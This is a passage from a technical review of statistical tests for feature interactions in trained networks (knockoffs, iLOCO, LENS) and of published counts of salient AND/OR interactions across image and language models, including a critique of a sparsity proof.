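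Diamond controlled the false discovery rate with every type of model tested, but only when it included the step that removes additive effects. Ordinary feedforward networks and a transformer designed for tables had the most power. A convolutional network, which is poorly suited to tables, found fewer true interactions but kept the false discovery rate within the target. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also tried permutation p-values with both Benjamini procedures, and a shortcut that assigns each pair the higher of its two features' own false discovery rates. All three failed to control the false discovery rate.

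A test that keeps its false discovery rate far below the target leaves out real interactions that it could have reported. Both teams acknowledge that their methods are conservative and could gain power from a better estimate of the false discovery rate.

One of Diamond's robustness checks is weaker than it sounds. Chen, Jiang and colleagues shuffled each column separately to make knockoffs that were meant to be invalid, and the error control still held. But the simulated features are all drawn at random from the same uniform distribution. If the draws are independent, as they appear to be, shuffling destroys no correlations and the shuffled columns are valid knockoffs. For the same reason, these simulations are an easy setting for knockoffs in general. Tests with strongly correlated features would be more informative.

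### Flies, diabetes and mortality

Nobody has a complete list of the true interactions in real data, so both teams checked their results against published biology. They predicted which of 7,809 stretches of fruit fly DNA are enhancers, which drive gene activity. The features were measurements of 23 transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) and 13 chemical modifications of the proteins that package DNA. They also predicted mortality among 14,407 participants in a US health survey. Chen, Noble and Lu set a target false discovery rate of 10%. They used two kinds of score, so DeepROCK has two counts in each table cell.

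| Method and data | Pairs examined | On a list of known interactions | Other published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepROCK, flies | 17 and 14 | 9 and 7 | 3 and 4 |
| Diamond with a feedforward network, flies | top 5 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepROCK, mortality | 7 and 12 | no list | 6 and 10 |
| Diamond, mortality | top 10 | no list | 3 |

The fly results are encouraging, especially since the permutation methods put no known interactions in their top five. In DeepROCK's two fly lists, 5 pairs (29%) and 3 pairs (21%) have no published support. Both rates exceed the 10% target, but the list of known interactions is incomplete, so some of the unsupported pairs may be real.

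Both papers explain unsupported fly pairs as transitive effects, in which A and C may also score highly because A interacts with B and B interacts with C. Transitive pairs don't always fit the definition of a non-additive interaction, though Chen, Jiang and colleagues write that they do. If the output is AB + BC, one term leaves out C and the other leaves out A, so A and C don't interact under the papers' definition, and reporting them as an interaction is a false discovery.

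The mortality results are harder to judge. For the same survey, a far larger share of DeepROCK's pairs than of Diamond's had support in the literature. The pairs may differ in quality, or the two searches may have counted support differently. Searching the literature for randomly chosen pairs would show how easy it is to find support for any pair.

In a third dataset, with 442 diabetes patients, Diamond found an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides with three types of model. With a transformer, it instead found two others, between blood pressure and high-density lipoproteins and between age and sex. The null hypothesis is about the patients, so the answer shouldn't depend on which model the researcher picks. But each model can miss some of the true interactions, and a test with limited power will then give different lists for different models.

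### iLOCO: leaving features out

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, measure an interaction by how much it improves the model's predictions. They retrain the model without feature j and call the rise in its prediction error on new data Δ_j. They do the same without feature k, and then without both. The score is

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk}$$

Leaving out either feature j or feature k removes that feature's own contribution and the interaction between them. Leaving out both removes both contributions but the interaction only once, so adding the two separate increases in error and subtracting the joint increase gives the interaction's contribution. If the error rises by 0.06 without j, 0.05 without k and 0.08 without both, the interaction contributes 0.06 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.03.

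Correlated features lower the score. If j and k are near copies, dropping either one raises the error only slightly because the other takes its place, but dropping both can raise it a lot. For example, if the error rises by 0 without j, 0.01 without k and 0.08 without both, the score is −0.07. Little and colleagues treat a strongly negative score as a useful sign that two features matter but duplicate each other. However, if a pair both interacts and overlaps, its score may be close to zero.

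One way to get a confidence interval is to train the four models on half of the data and compute the score separately for each row of the other half. The interval is then calculated from the average of these scores and its standard error. With 400 test rows, an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the 90% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.055. It excludes zero, so this interaction is statistically significant at the 10% level.

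The null hypothesis here is that the score is zero for these four trained models on new data from the same source. Training on a different half of the data would produce different models, and the interval doesn't account for that variation.

Testing every pair of 30 features this way takes 466 models. Little and colleagues also offer a faster version that trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of the rows and features. To get predictions without feature j, they average the small models that did not use it. This took just over three minutes for 500 features and 10,000 rows, while the H-statistic would have taken more than six days for only 100 features and 1,000 rows. The fast version works only if the collection of small models is the model of interest, so it can't explain an existing network.

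In simulations with a non-interacting pair, the data-splitting version's 90% intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time once the sample was large enough. The fast version's intervals contained it slightly more often than intended. These figures come from 50 repetitions, so each has a standard error of about four percentage points.

Another simulation contained a product of three features. Little and colleagues count one pair of those features as non-interacting, whereas both knockoff papers count every pair within such a product as a true interaction. The data-splitting version ranked that pair first about a quarter of the time. Little and colleagues suggest that splitting a small sample made the scores unstable, but the score itself is a more likely cause. Leaving out any one of the three features removes the whole product, so Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₁₂ each include its full value,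 and so does the pair's score. The product's three pairs therefore tie for the highest score, and each should rank first about a third of the time.

A result from real data also shows that the score can be high without an interaction. In a dataset of 1,728 cars, the fast version listed the pair "4 doors" and "5+ doors" among the most important interactions. No car has both, so the two columns allow only three combinations. Separate effects can fit any three values exactly, so an interaction between the columns is impossible. The score probably reflects the dependence between them.

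The results for 15,972 cocktail recipes are more believable. The significant pairs included coffee liqueur with espresso and triple sec with agave syrup. Cranberry juice with black raspberry liqueur also scored fairly high, but with much more uncertainty.

Each interval has its own 10% error rate, with no control of the false discovery rate among the pairs whose intervals exclude zero. The car data have 105 pairs, so about ten intervals would exclude zero even if no pair interacted.

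### LENS: training a second model

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, tests whether a second model learns the same interaction from different data. They split the data into three parts, train a model on each of the first two, and keep the third for the test. For each pair of features, they build a table of average predictions and remove the row and column averages, which leaves only the interaction pattern. They then measure how much of the first model's pattern the second model reproduces.

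In French motor insurance data, vehicle age and brand had the strongest interaction in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The second model reproduced only 3% of the fifth-strongest interaction, between vehicle age and region, though a size cutoff could easily have kept both interactions.

Two models can also share a pattern that is too weak to matter. LENS therefore requires the reproduced strength to be significantly above a floor, which is the largest of three values: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical pair's strength, and 2% of the spread of the predictions. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure then corrects for the number of pairs. The null hypothesis concerns the learning algorithm, since an interaction counts as real if the algorithm learns it again from fresh data. An interaction that the algorithm consistently attributes to the wrong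 one of two correlated pairs therefore also counts as real.

The insurance test used 179,000 rows, which made the standard errors tiny. The brand pair was about 370 standard errors above its floor, and the region pair was about 270 below its floor. Gao and Sun acknowledge that in such cases the floor, rather than the significance level, determines which interactions are listed. With this much data, LENS amounts to a size cutoff on effects confirmed with a second model.

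On the same ten synthetic functions, LENS recovered 91% of the material interactions without selecting a false pair, while Diamond recovered 45% with the same type of tree model. An interaction counts as material if it moves the predictions by at least 2% of their spread. LENS uses the same cutoff as one of its own minimum thresholds, so the benchmark excludes weak interactions that LENS would miss by design. The twofold difference is still large, and it is consistent with Diamond's reputation for being conservative.

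### What the tests can't cover

All of these tests involve training new models, so you can't simply apply one to a finished network.

| Test | Null hypothesis for a pair | What it concerns | Models to train for 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-statistic with bootstrap | The true relationship has no interactions | The data | An additive model, the full model, and one more per artificial dataset |
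| DeepROCK and Diamond | The outcome is independent of the pair's interaction, given the real ones | The data | 1 |
| iLOCO with data splitting | Leaving out both features raises the error by the sum of the two separate rises | The trained models on new data | 466 |
| LENS | A second model doesn't reproduce the pattern strongly enough | The learning algorithm | 2 |

Knockoffs look undemanding in this table, but they need an accurate model of how the features vary together. Romano and colleagues stress that control of the false discovery rate relies entirely on this model. The requirement is realistic in genetics, where good models of DNA variation exist. Unlabelled data also help, since generating knockoffs doesn't require the outcome. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates knockoffs for single features with a diffusion model, a type of network better known for producing images. In simulations,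 these gave more power than knockoffs from an autoencoder while keeping the false discovery rate to its target. According to *SelectPFN* (2026), however, power depends entirely on how the analyst scores the features, so good knockoffs don't guarantee it.

Knockoffs are much harder to build for text than for a table of measurements. A knockoff, or fake, for "good" in "not very good" would have to fit the surrounding words as well as the real word does, while adding no information about the review. Using such fakes would also mean retraining the language model with twice as many inputs. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) avoids the need for fake words by applying knockoffs to features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals. However, it tests the features one at a time.

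DeepROCK, Diamond and LENS also cover only pairs of features. Thirty features have 4,060 triples and 27,405 sets of four, and correcting for that many tests would require much stronger evidence for each set. iLOCO and the H-statistic have formulas for larger sets, but the number of candidate sets grows just as quickly.

The tests in the table all average over a dataset, so none gives a p-value for an interaction in a single prediction, such as the −2.8 for "not good" in one review. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) deals with locally important interactions, but in random forests. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) applies to trained models in general. It masks a feature's information and tests whether the model's performance changes. This gives exact p-values, but for single features and over a whole dataset.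 Masking two features separately and then together might extend the idea to pairs.

A researcher could test whether training reliably produces the −2.8 interaction for a single review by retraining the network on several fresh samples of data and measuring how much the value varies. This is practical for a small sentiment network, but retraining a large language model several times to check one interaction would take far too much compute.

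## How many salient interactions different networks and datasets show

Most published averages fall between 10 and 80 salient interactions per input, out of one or two thousand possible effects. These counts come from size cutoffs, not statistical tests.

The newest figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who in August 2026 computed AND and OR interactions for image networks, language models and PointNet, a network that classifies 3D point clouds. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. Earlier counts are mainly of historical interest because they come from older networks and follow different rules. In 2023, Li and Zhang reported 20 to 80 salient interactions per input for several small networks, and Ren and colleagues counted AND interactions in three language models and a small network trained on television news data. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge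 in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) added counts for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Source | Network | Dataset | Variables | Type | Cutoff | Mean count per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | VGG-16, ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | ImageNet photographs | 10 | AND-OR | 2% of average output change | 10.2 to 79.1 across all the 2026 models |
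| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, Phi-4 | 100 sentences on news topics | 10 | AND-OR | same | same range |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | PointNet | ShapeNet motorbikes | 9 | AND-OR | same | same range |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | MLP-7, VGG-11, ResNet-20 | MNIST | 10 | AND-OR | 5% of largest effect over all images | 21.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | MLP-7, VGG-11, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 12 | AND-OR | same | 45.6 |
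| Ren and colleagues, 2023 | OPT-1.3B | SQuAD sentences | 10 | AND | 5% of largest effect on the input | 28.73 ± 52.37 |
| Ren and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | SQuAD sentences | 10 | AND | same | 50.53 ± 40.37 |
| Ren and colleagues, 2023 | Aquila-7B | SQuAD sentences | 10 | AND | same | 30.13 ± 26.20 |
| Ren and colleagues, 2023 | Five-layer MLP | TV news | 10 | AND | 10% of largest effect on the input | 54.42 ± 36.81 |
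| Li and Zhang, 2023 | Several small networks | Tables, images, point clouds | varies | AND-OR | 5% of largest effect on the input | about 20 to 80 |

An MLP is a plain feedforward network, and VGG and ResNet are families of image networks. The number after a language model's name is its parameter count, so OPT-1.3B has 1.3 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues don't say which models produced 10.2 and 79.1, though the two figures could describe quite different behaviour. Every count in the table includes single-variable effects, so a network in which ten phrases each contribute separately, with no interactions, would have a count of ten. A model that averages 10.2 may therefore be close to additive on the inputs tested. One that averages 79.1 must use many combinations of variables, because ten variables have at most 20 single-variable effects (ten AND and ten OR).

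An AND effect and an OR effect on a single word are the same, since each appears exactly when the word is visible, so counting both is questionable. Cheng and colleagues merge them before counting. The 2026 paper's total of 2,048 possible effects includes both, and its fitting objective has the same value whether a word gets one effect of 1 or two effects of 0.5. Counting the two separately could raise an average count by up to ten. Splitting each count by order would remove this ambiguity and show how many salient effects involve more than one variable.

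All these counts come from papers co-written by Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The closest figures from another group are the 82 to 370 coefficients per review that SPEX found, but those are Fourier coefficients, so they can't be compared with AND and OR effects.

### Which rows can be compared

The best comparison in the table is among the three language models from 2023. Ren and colleagues tested them on the same 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, using ten words per sentence and the same cutoff rule. LLaMA-7B averaged about 20 more salient interactions than Aquila-7B. If the ± figures are standard deviations across sentences, each average has a standard error below 2, so chance can't explain the difference. The gap of 1.4 between OPT-1.3B and Aquila-7B is within the error.

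The number of salient interactions varies a lot between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is almost twice the mean. Since a count can't be negative, a minority of sentences must have far more salient interactions than average. For example, 17 interactions on 95% of the sentences and 257 on the other 5% would produce the published mean and standard deviation. The mean of about 29 may therefore be far from the count for almost every sentence, and a median would be more informative.

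CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset than MNIST, but its row also uses more variables, twelve instead of ten. Excluding the empty sets, ten variables have 2,046 AND and OR effects, and twelve have 8,190. CIFAR-10 has twice as many salient effects as MNIST, but they make up a smaller share of the possible effects, 0.6% compared with 1.1%, so neither figure shows which dataset requires more interactions. Cheng and colleagues could check this without running the networks again. For any two patches, 1,024 of the 4,096 masked versions of each CIFAR-10 image keep both visible, and a ten-variable count needs only the outputs for those versions.

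Their cutoff is also 5% of the largest effect on any image in the set, so a single extreme image raises it for all the others. If the largest effect is 10 in the whole set and 3 on a particular image, the cutoff for that image is 0.5, whereas Li and Zhang's older rule would set it at 0.15. The shared cutoff is never lower than the one for an individual image, so these counts are smaller than they would be under the older rule. Cheng and colleagues also give only one average per dataset across three architectures, so readers can't tell from the table whether a ResNet uses fewer interactions than an MLP.

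Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. The 2023 counts for language models include only AND effects, while the 2026 counts use the mixture of AND and OR effects with the smallest total size. A single OR effect can replace 1,023 AND effects, as in the sky example. The cutoffs also differ. On "not very good", the 5% rule keeps four effects and the 2% rule keeps six. The similarity between the 2023 range (20 to 80) and the 2026 range (10.2 to 79.1) is therefore partly a coincidence, and it isn't evidence that three years of progress left the number unchanged.

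Li and Zhang's range should also be treated with caution because they appear to have read it from curves averaged over many inputs, which can overstate the average count. Suppose one input has 10 effects of size 1, another has 90, and all other effects are zero. The average count is 50, but on the averaged curve the effects ranked 11th to 90th have a size of 0.5. This is well above a 5% cutoff, so counting from the curve would give 90.

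The limit on the noise term seems to matter little, at least over a narrow range. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues got almost the same effects when they changed the limit from 3% to 5% of the output difference. This suggests that small differences in the limit don't explain much of the disagreement between papers.

Two other papers from 2026, on fine-tuning and on pruning, give 50 to 150 salient interactions as typical and cite the 2023 work of Ren and colleagues. The averages in that work are lower, between 29 and 54. Many individual sentences probably have 50 to 150 interactions, given the large spread, but that range is a poor summary of the averages. It is closer to the range in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*.

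### The choice of words and image blocks

The number of salient interactions for the same network and input can change with the experimenter's choice of variables. In the three-word example, masking "not", "very" and "good" separately gives four salient effects under the 5% rule. If the experimenter leaves "not" visible and masks only the other two words, there are three effects, all salient, with values of −0.8 for "good", 0.62 for "very good" and 0.1 for "very". If the experimenter treats "not very" as a single variable, the effects are 2.0 for "good", −2.18 for the phrase together with "good", and −0.1 for the phrase alone. Only the first two are salient, because the third falls below the cutoff.

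The interactions on the list change along with their number. When "not" is always visible, the −2.8 effect for "not good" disappears from the list, and the effect of "good" becomes negative. Each list correctly describes the network's response to a different set of maskings.

Zhang and colleagues pick meaningful words and phrases from each sentence by hand. This is sensible, because it makes the explanation readable and avoids masking half of a fixed expression, which would often produce an odd input. But it tends to lower the count of salient interactions. If "green hand" is one variable, the interaction between its two words becomes part of a single-variable effect. Another researcher might also pick different phrases from the same sentence, and the effect of this on the average has not been estimated. Repeating the count with several independent selections would show how much the average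 depends on the choice of phrases.

For photographs, each network's own activations determine which ten of the 25 blocks are masked, so the masked blocks may differ between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 even for the same photograph. A difference between their counts of salient interactions could then come from the choice of blocks. Using the same ten blocks for every image network would make the comparison fairer.

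High activation is a reasonable guide to which blocks matter, but strong edges in the background can also produce it. The fifteen blocks that remain visible may be enough to identify the object. Masking the other ten then changes the output only slightly, and the count describes small adjustments to an output the network could already produce from the visible blocks. If this happened on most images, the cutoff would also shrink, because it is a percentage of the average output change, and these small adjustments would count as salient.

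Cheng and colleagues instead took twelve random patches from the centre of each CIFAR-10 image, which together cover less than a fifth of the picture. For digits, they took ten small patches from the foreground. Random patches are less likely than the most activated ones to include the parts that matter most, so they should produce fewer strong effects, other things being equal.

### Does the count depend on model size?

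Zhang and colleagues write that sparsity remained relatively stable across all the model sizes they tested, and conclude that it is "an intrinsic organizing principle" of what networks learn. Their Qwen2.5 models are good for comparing sizes because they share one design and range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a factor of 28.

Their evidence is a plot of all the effects in each model, sorted by size. It can show that every model has a few large effects and a long tail of small ones, but it is a poor way to compare how many effects are salient. With 2,048 effects per input, 20 salient ones take up 1% of the width and 70 take up 3.4%, so the two curves would look nearly the same by eye. The claim is therefore consistent with a more than threefold difference between models, and their own averages differ by almost eightfold across all the models.

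A table of each Qwen model's average would be a much better test, though small differences would still be hard to detect. If the counts vary between sentences as much as they did in 2023, an average over 100 sentences would have a standard error of about 3 to 5. A steady increase from 30 to 50 across the five sizes would probably be visible, but an increase from 30 to 35 would not.

The 2023 counts support the claim only weakly. LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B have about the same number of parameters, but their counts differ by 20, while the much smaller OPT-1.3B has the same count as Aquila-7B. The number of parameters clearly isn't the only influence. The three models also differ in training data and other respects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

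The method could hide an effect of model size in several ways. A larger model might combine information from forty words where a small one combines five, but a test with ten phrases can't detect combinations of forty. The cutoff also rises with a model's average output change, so an interaction of the same strength can count as salient in a small model but not in a large one. And if v is the log odds of each model's predicted next token, the method explains different outputs when two models predict different tokens for the same prompt.

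Salient interactions seem to stay sparse as models grow, up to 14 billion parameters. This doesn't establish that sparsity is an intrinsic principle, because the small number of variables and an objective that favours short lists could be keeping every count low.

### What an untrained network would show

The natural control is to count salient interactions in the same network before training. If the untrained network had just as few, sparsity would be little evidence of what the network had learned. The August 2026 paper doesn't include this control, and none of the averages in the table has one.

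If the outputs on all 1,024 masked versions of an input were independent random numbers with the same spread, about 650 of the AND effects would exceed 5% of the largest effect. The three language models had only 29 to 51 such effects, so their outputs have a lot of structure.

But even with random weights, a network usually produces similar outputs for similar inputs, unlike a list of random numbers. If its output responded to each variable almost separately, it would have few salient effects without having learned anything. Since a relative cutoff always keeps some effects, studies that use an untrained network as a control should report its count under both the trained network's cutoff and the untrained network's own.

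Training curves give some indirect evidence. In the network that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, medium- and high-order effects weakened relative to low-order ones early in training. This suggests that a network starts with relatively more of its strength in complicated combinations, and that learning simplifies it at first. The untrained network probably had different interactions from the trained one, but the curves don't show how many it had.

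### Changes during training

The network in that experiment was VGG-16, trained for 256 epochs (passes through the training data) on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. Zhang and colleagues computed its interactions on 200 images at successive stages of training. After eight epochs, most of the strength was in first- and second-order effects. Before the network began to overfit, or fit peculiarities of its training images, the low-order effects strengthened while the others weakened. Once overfitting began, medium- and high-order effects grew again.

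These results measure the strength of interactions, not their number. For each order, the salient positive effects and the salient negative effects are added up, then divided by the average strength across orders. This division is needed because a network's outputs become much larger during training, and the raw totals would mostly reflect that growth.

As a result, an order can seem to weaken while its effects are growing. Suppose low-order strength rises from 10 to 40 and high-order strength from 5 to 10. The high-order share falls from 33% to 20%, although high-order strength has doubled. The number of salient high-order effects could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Plotting the count and the unnormalised strength next to the normalised curve would show which happened.

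In the 2021 paper by Ren and colleagues, fewer dividends accounted for the same share of the output in adversarially trained networks. This makes a lower count under a relative cutoff likely, but not certain, because a network can have one dominant effect that accounts for most of the output and still have fifty others just above the cutoff.

### Changes from layer to layer

Cheng and colleagues studied how interactions change between the layers of a trained network. They trained a linear classifier on the features at each layer and used its log odds as v. They then measured how much of each layer's interaction strength was also present at the final layer.

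In most of the networks, early and middle layers built the interactions that the final layer uses, along with many that it doesn't. Later layers removed the extra ones. The pattern varied with architecture and dataset. In ResNet-20, the later layers mainly removed high-order interactions. In MLP-7 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the early layers had few usable interactions, and the later layers added them gradually, with few extras.

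In this work, "forgotten" and "new" describe changes in an interaction's strength. If an interaction has an effect of 3 at a middle layer and 2 at the final layer, 2 counts as shared and 1 as forgotten. If the effects are 2 and 3, 1 counts as new. In both cases the same interaction is present at both layers, so the number of interactions doesn't change.

The method can also miss an interaction in an early layer if the layer contains the information in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The interaction will then seem to emerge in a later layer, even though the network has only made existing information easier for the classifier to use.

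### Fine-tuning language models

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked interactions while fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as labelling emotions and answering legal questions. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

During roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions, mostly of high order, and gained few. After that, the losses nearly stopped and many new interactions appeared, again mostly of high order. The 2026 paper reports this pattern for both the number of interactions and their total strength, so the count presumably fell and then rose.

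By contrast, the interactions that survived were mostly of low order, and the set hardly changed after the first 1,000 steps, but their effects kept getting stronger. A researcher who tracked only the strength of all interactions could not tell this growth apart from the arrival of new ones.

The definitions probably inflate the number of new interactions. An interaction counts as preserved only if it has been present at every step measured so far, and any other interaction present counts as newly emerged. Suppose the cutoff is 0.08 and an interaction in the original model has an effect of 0.09. If the effect dips to 0.07 at one checkpoint and then returns to 0.09, the interaction counts as new from then on. Many effects lie close to the cutoff, so some interactions will be counted as new even without any real learning. Counting an interaction as new only if its effect rises clearly above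 the cutoff would reduce the problem.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe the later stage as overfitting, partly because the new interactions appear as the gap between training and test loss widens. Both increase with training time, so the timing alone is weak evidence that one causes the other. The researchers also predicted the correct token from each group of interactions separately, and the preserved group gave a lower test loss than the removed group. Some of that difference arises because the positive and negative effects in the removed group nearly cancel, leaving log odds near 0 and a probability near one half on every prompt.

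### Pruning

Pruning removes some of a network's parameters to make it smaller. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* follows two image networks, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, as they lose more parameters. Here, low-order interactions involve one to three variables, and high-order interactions involve four or more. The table shows shares of the original strength.

| Stage | Pruned from ResNet-56 | Pruned from VGG-19 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Low-order strength preserved | High-order strength preserved |
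|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light pruning | up to 14.6% | up to 59.8% | about 92% | 82% | 30% |
| Heavier pruning | up to 39.7% | up to 77.4% | falls to about 10% | falls to 10% | falls to 1% |
| Extreme pruning | up to 50.2% | up to 99.2% | about 10% | 10% | 1% |

Light pruning removes most of the high-order strength without hurting accuracy. Accuracy collapses when the low-order effects disappear, eventually falling to the level of guessing among ten classes. Pruning one part of a network at a time shows a similar difference in the paper's experiments on twelve networks, including four language models. Removals that did little harm left about 70% of the low-order strength in place, compared with about 40% for removals that did a lot of harm.

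Because the shares are weighted by strength, they don't show how many interactions survive. Suppose a network has ten low-order interactions, one with an effect of 8 and nine with effects of 0.2. If pruning removes the nine small ones, 82% of the strength survives but only 10% of the interactions. Pruning also creates interactions that weren't salient before, and these aren't included in the preserved shares. The total number of salient interactions could therefore stay steady while much of the original set disappears. For example, an interaction whose effect changes sign counts as both removed and newly emerged, which lowers the preserved share but leaves the total count unchanged.

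The link between high-order effects and accuracy is also less surprising than it looks. Accuracy depends only on outputs for full images, where every interaction is active, so removing effects that nearly cancel there can't change it much, whatever their order. During light pruning, about 96% of the removed strength cancelled out, so removing effects with a total size of 10 would change the output on the full image by about 0.4. The more informative result is that the cancelling effects were mostly high-order and that pruning removed them first.

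## Why the number is often small, and when it is not

Ten variables have 1,023 AND effects apart from the empty set, but Ren and colleagues found averages of only 29 to 51 salient ones in the three language models they tested. In their 2023 proof, they explain this by how a network's average output changes as more of its input is masked. They prove a limit on the number of salient effects when three conditions all hold. The limit also depends on how much the positive and negative effects cancel, which the conditions do not specify.

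### Three conditions on masked inputs

Let ū(m) be the average output over all masked inputs with exactly m variables visible, minus the output with everything masked. The conditions are:

- **Order limit:** no set of more than M variables has an effect, for some M below n.
- **Monotonicity:** ū(m) never falls as m increases.
- **Polynomial limit:** if m′ is at most m, then ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), for some positive constant p.

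The constant p describes how much of the output remains after masking. When half of an input's variables are visible, at least half of the average output must remain if p = 1, but only a quarter if p = 2.

Ren and colleagues argue that all three conditions are common. A pattern that needs 100 words and disappears when any one of them is missing is usually a sign of overfitting. Classifiers also have to handle partly hidden objects, so a well-trained one should be more confident when more of an object is visible, without failing completely when less of it is.

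In one example with five on-off variables, the output is x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂ + x₃. The output has five effects of size 1, one for each term, and x₄ and x₅ have no effect on it.

| Variables visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output ū | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

(They give 1.8 for three variables because they list one of the ten outputs as 0 instead of 1.) The average rises throughout, even though two variables are irrelevant. M is 3. The smallest p that works is 2, because going from four variables to five multiplies the average by 1.5625, which is (5/4)².

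### From averages to the sum at each order

Let A(k) be the sum of the effects of all sets of k variables. If m of the n variables are visible, a given set of k variables is fully visible in a fraction w(k) of the masked inputs, which is a ratio of two binomial coefficients. Averaging the outputs therefore gives

$$\bar u(m) = w(1)\,A(1) + w(2)\,A(2) + \dots + w(m)\,A(m), \qquad w(k) = \binom{m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

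In the example, A(1) = 2, A(2) = 2 and A(3) = 1. With three variables visible, the average is 3/5 of A(1), plus 3/10 of A(2), plus 1/10 of A(3), or 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.9.

The proof then works as follows:

1. Monotonicity keeps every average at or above zero. The polynomial limit with m′ = 1 keeps ū(m) at or below m^p · ū(1). Every average is therefore between 0 and n^p · ū(1).
2. The order limit sets A(k) to zero above order M, which leaves only M unknown sums.
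3. Since the averages are combinations of these sums, limits on the averages also limit the sums.

For M = 2, A(1) is exactly n · ū(1). A(2) is the rest of the full output, ū(n) − n · ū(1), so A(2) can't exceed (n^p − n) · ū(1). For larger M, Ren and colleagues show that each sum grows roughly as n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction to the exponent.

The growth is slow if p is small. Ren and colleagues report an average p of 1.18 for OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B and 1.11 for Aquila-7B. With p = 1.18, n^p is 15 for ten variables and 229 for a hundred, while the number of possible sets rises from 1,024 to about 10³⁰. But they measured p only with ten variables, so the figure for a hundred is an extrapolation.

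The correction δ has no fixed maximum. It can become large when the sums at different orders nearly cancel, and limiting the order to M prevents this only if M is well below n. The experiments used n = 10 and M = 9, so the limit excluded only the full set of ten.

With an order limit this weak, the other two conditions allow very large sums. Suppose the averages for zero to five visible variables are 0, 1, 2, 2, 2.8 and 2.8, then stay at 2.8. They meet the monotonicity condition and the polynomial limit with p = 1.2. But with ten variables, the fifth-order effects sum to about −1,560, while n^p · ū(1) is only 16. A slightly adjusted sequence also meets the order limit with M = 9 and still has a fifth-order sum of about −1,400.

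### Cancellation and the count

A small sum doesn't imply few effects, because positive and negative effects can cancel. The cancellation ratio measures how much of the total size of the effects survives in their sum:

$$\eta(k) = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k} I(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)|}$$

If six effects are +1 and four are −1, the sum is 2, the total size is 10, and η is 0.2. The ratio is 1 or −1 if all the effects have the same sign, and 0 if they cancel completely.

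Every salient effect adds at least the cutoff τ to the total size. The number of salient effects of order k, written R(k), therefore satisfies

$$R(k) \le \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{|S|=k}|I(S)| = \frac{|A(k)|}{\tau\,|\eta(k)|}$$

Suppose the sum at some order is 2 and the cutoff is 0.5. Without cancellation, at most four effects can be salient. The limit rises to 40 if η is 0.1 and to 400 if η is 0.01. With ten variables, a limit of 400 is useless because there are at most 252 sets of any one order.

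A network can meet all three conditions and still have many large effects. Suppose each of ten words adds 1 to the output, and each set of two to five words has an effect of +1 or −1, with equal numbers of each sign at every order (one of the 45 pairs has no effect). The effects of these sets cancel in every average, so ū(m) = m. The conditions hold with M = 5 and p = 1, but 636 effects have size 1. The three conditions therefore guarantee sparsity only if η isn't too small.

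Ren and colleagues acknowledge that near-complete cancellation raises the bound, but say the count stays far below the number of possible sets unless η is exponentially small. That is reasonable for large n. With ten variables, however, an η of a few percent already makes the bound uninformative.

### The bound and the real counts

| Network | Average count | Average upper bound | Bound as a share of 1,024 subsets |
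|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.73 | 197.84 | 19% |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.53 | 293.20 | 29% |
| Aquila-7B | 30.13 | 184.23 | 18% |
| Five-layer MLP on TV news | 54.42 | 229.11 | 22% |

The bound is four to seven times the count, and much of the gap comes from the largest effects. Under the 5% rule for the language models, the largest effect is 20 times the cutoff, so it adds 20 to the bound but only 1 to the count.

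When the formula uses the exact sums and ratios, the bound equals the total absolute effect divided by the cutoff. For OPT-1.3B, a bound of 197.84 means the absolute effects add up to about 9.9 times the largest one. Anyone who can calculate this total already knows every effect and can count the salient ones directly. The table is therefore a consistency check on the formula. Predicting the number of salient effects would require limits on p, δ and η that don't come from the effects themselves.

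Ren and colleagues also argue that most effects below the cutoff are exactly zero. Each effect is calculated by adding and subtracting up to 1,024 outputs, and they consider it unrealistic that these would almost cancel but leave a tiny remainder. But this can easily happen. If two words each add 1 to the log odds and together add 2.01, the pair has an effect of 0.01. Their curves also show effects shrinking roughly exponentially below the cutoff, which is hard to reconcile with most of them being zero.

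### How often the conditions hold

They tested monotonicity on SQuAD sentences with ten words as variables.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with monotonic averages | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
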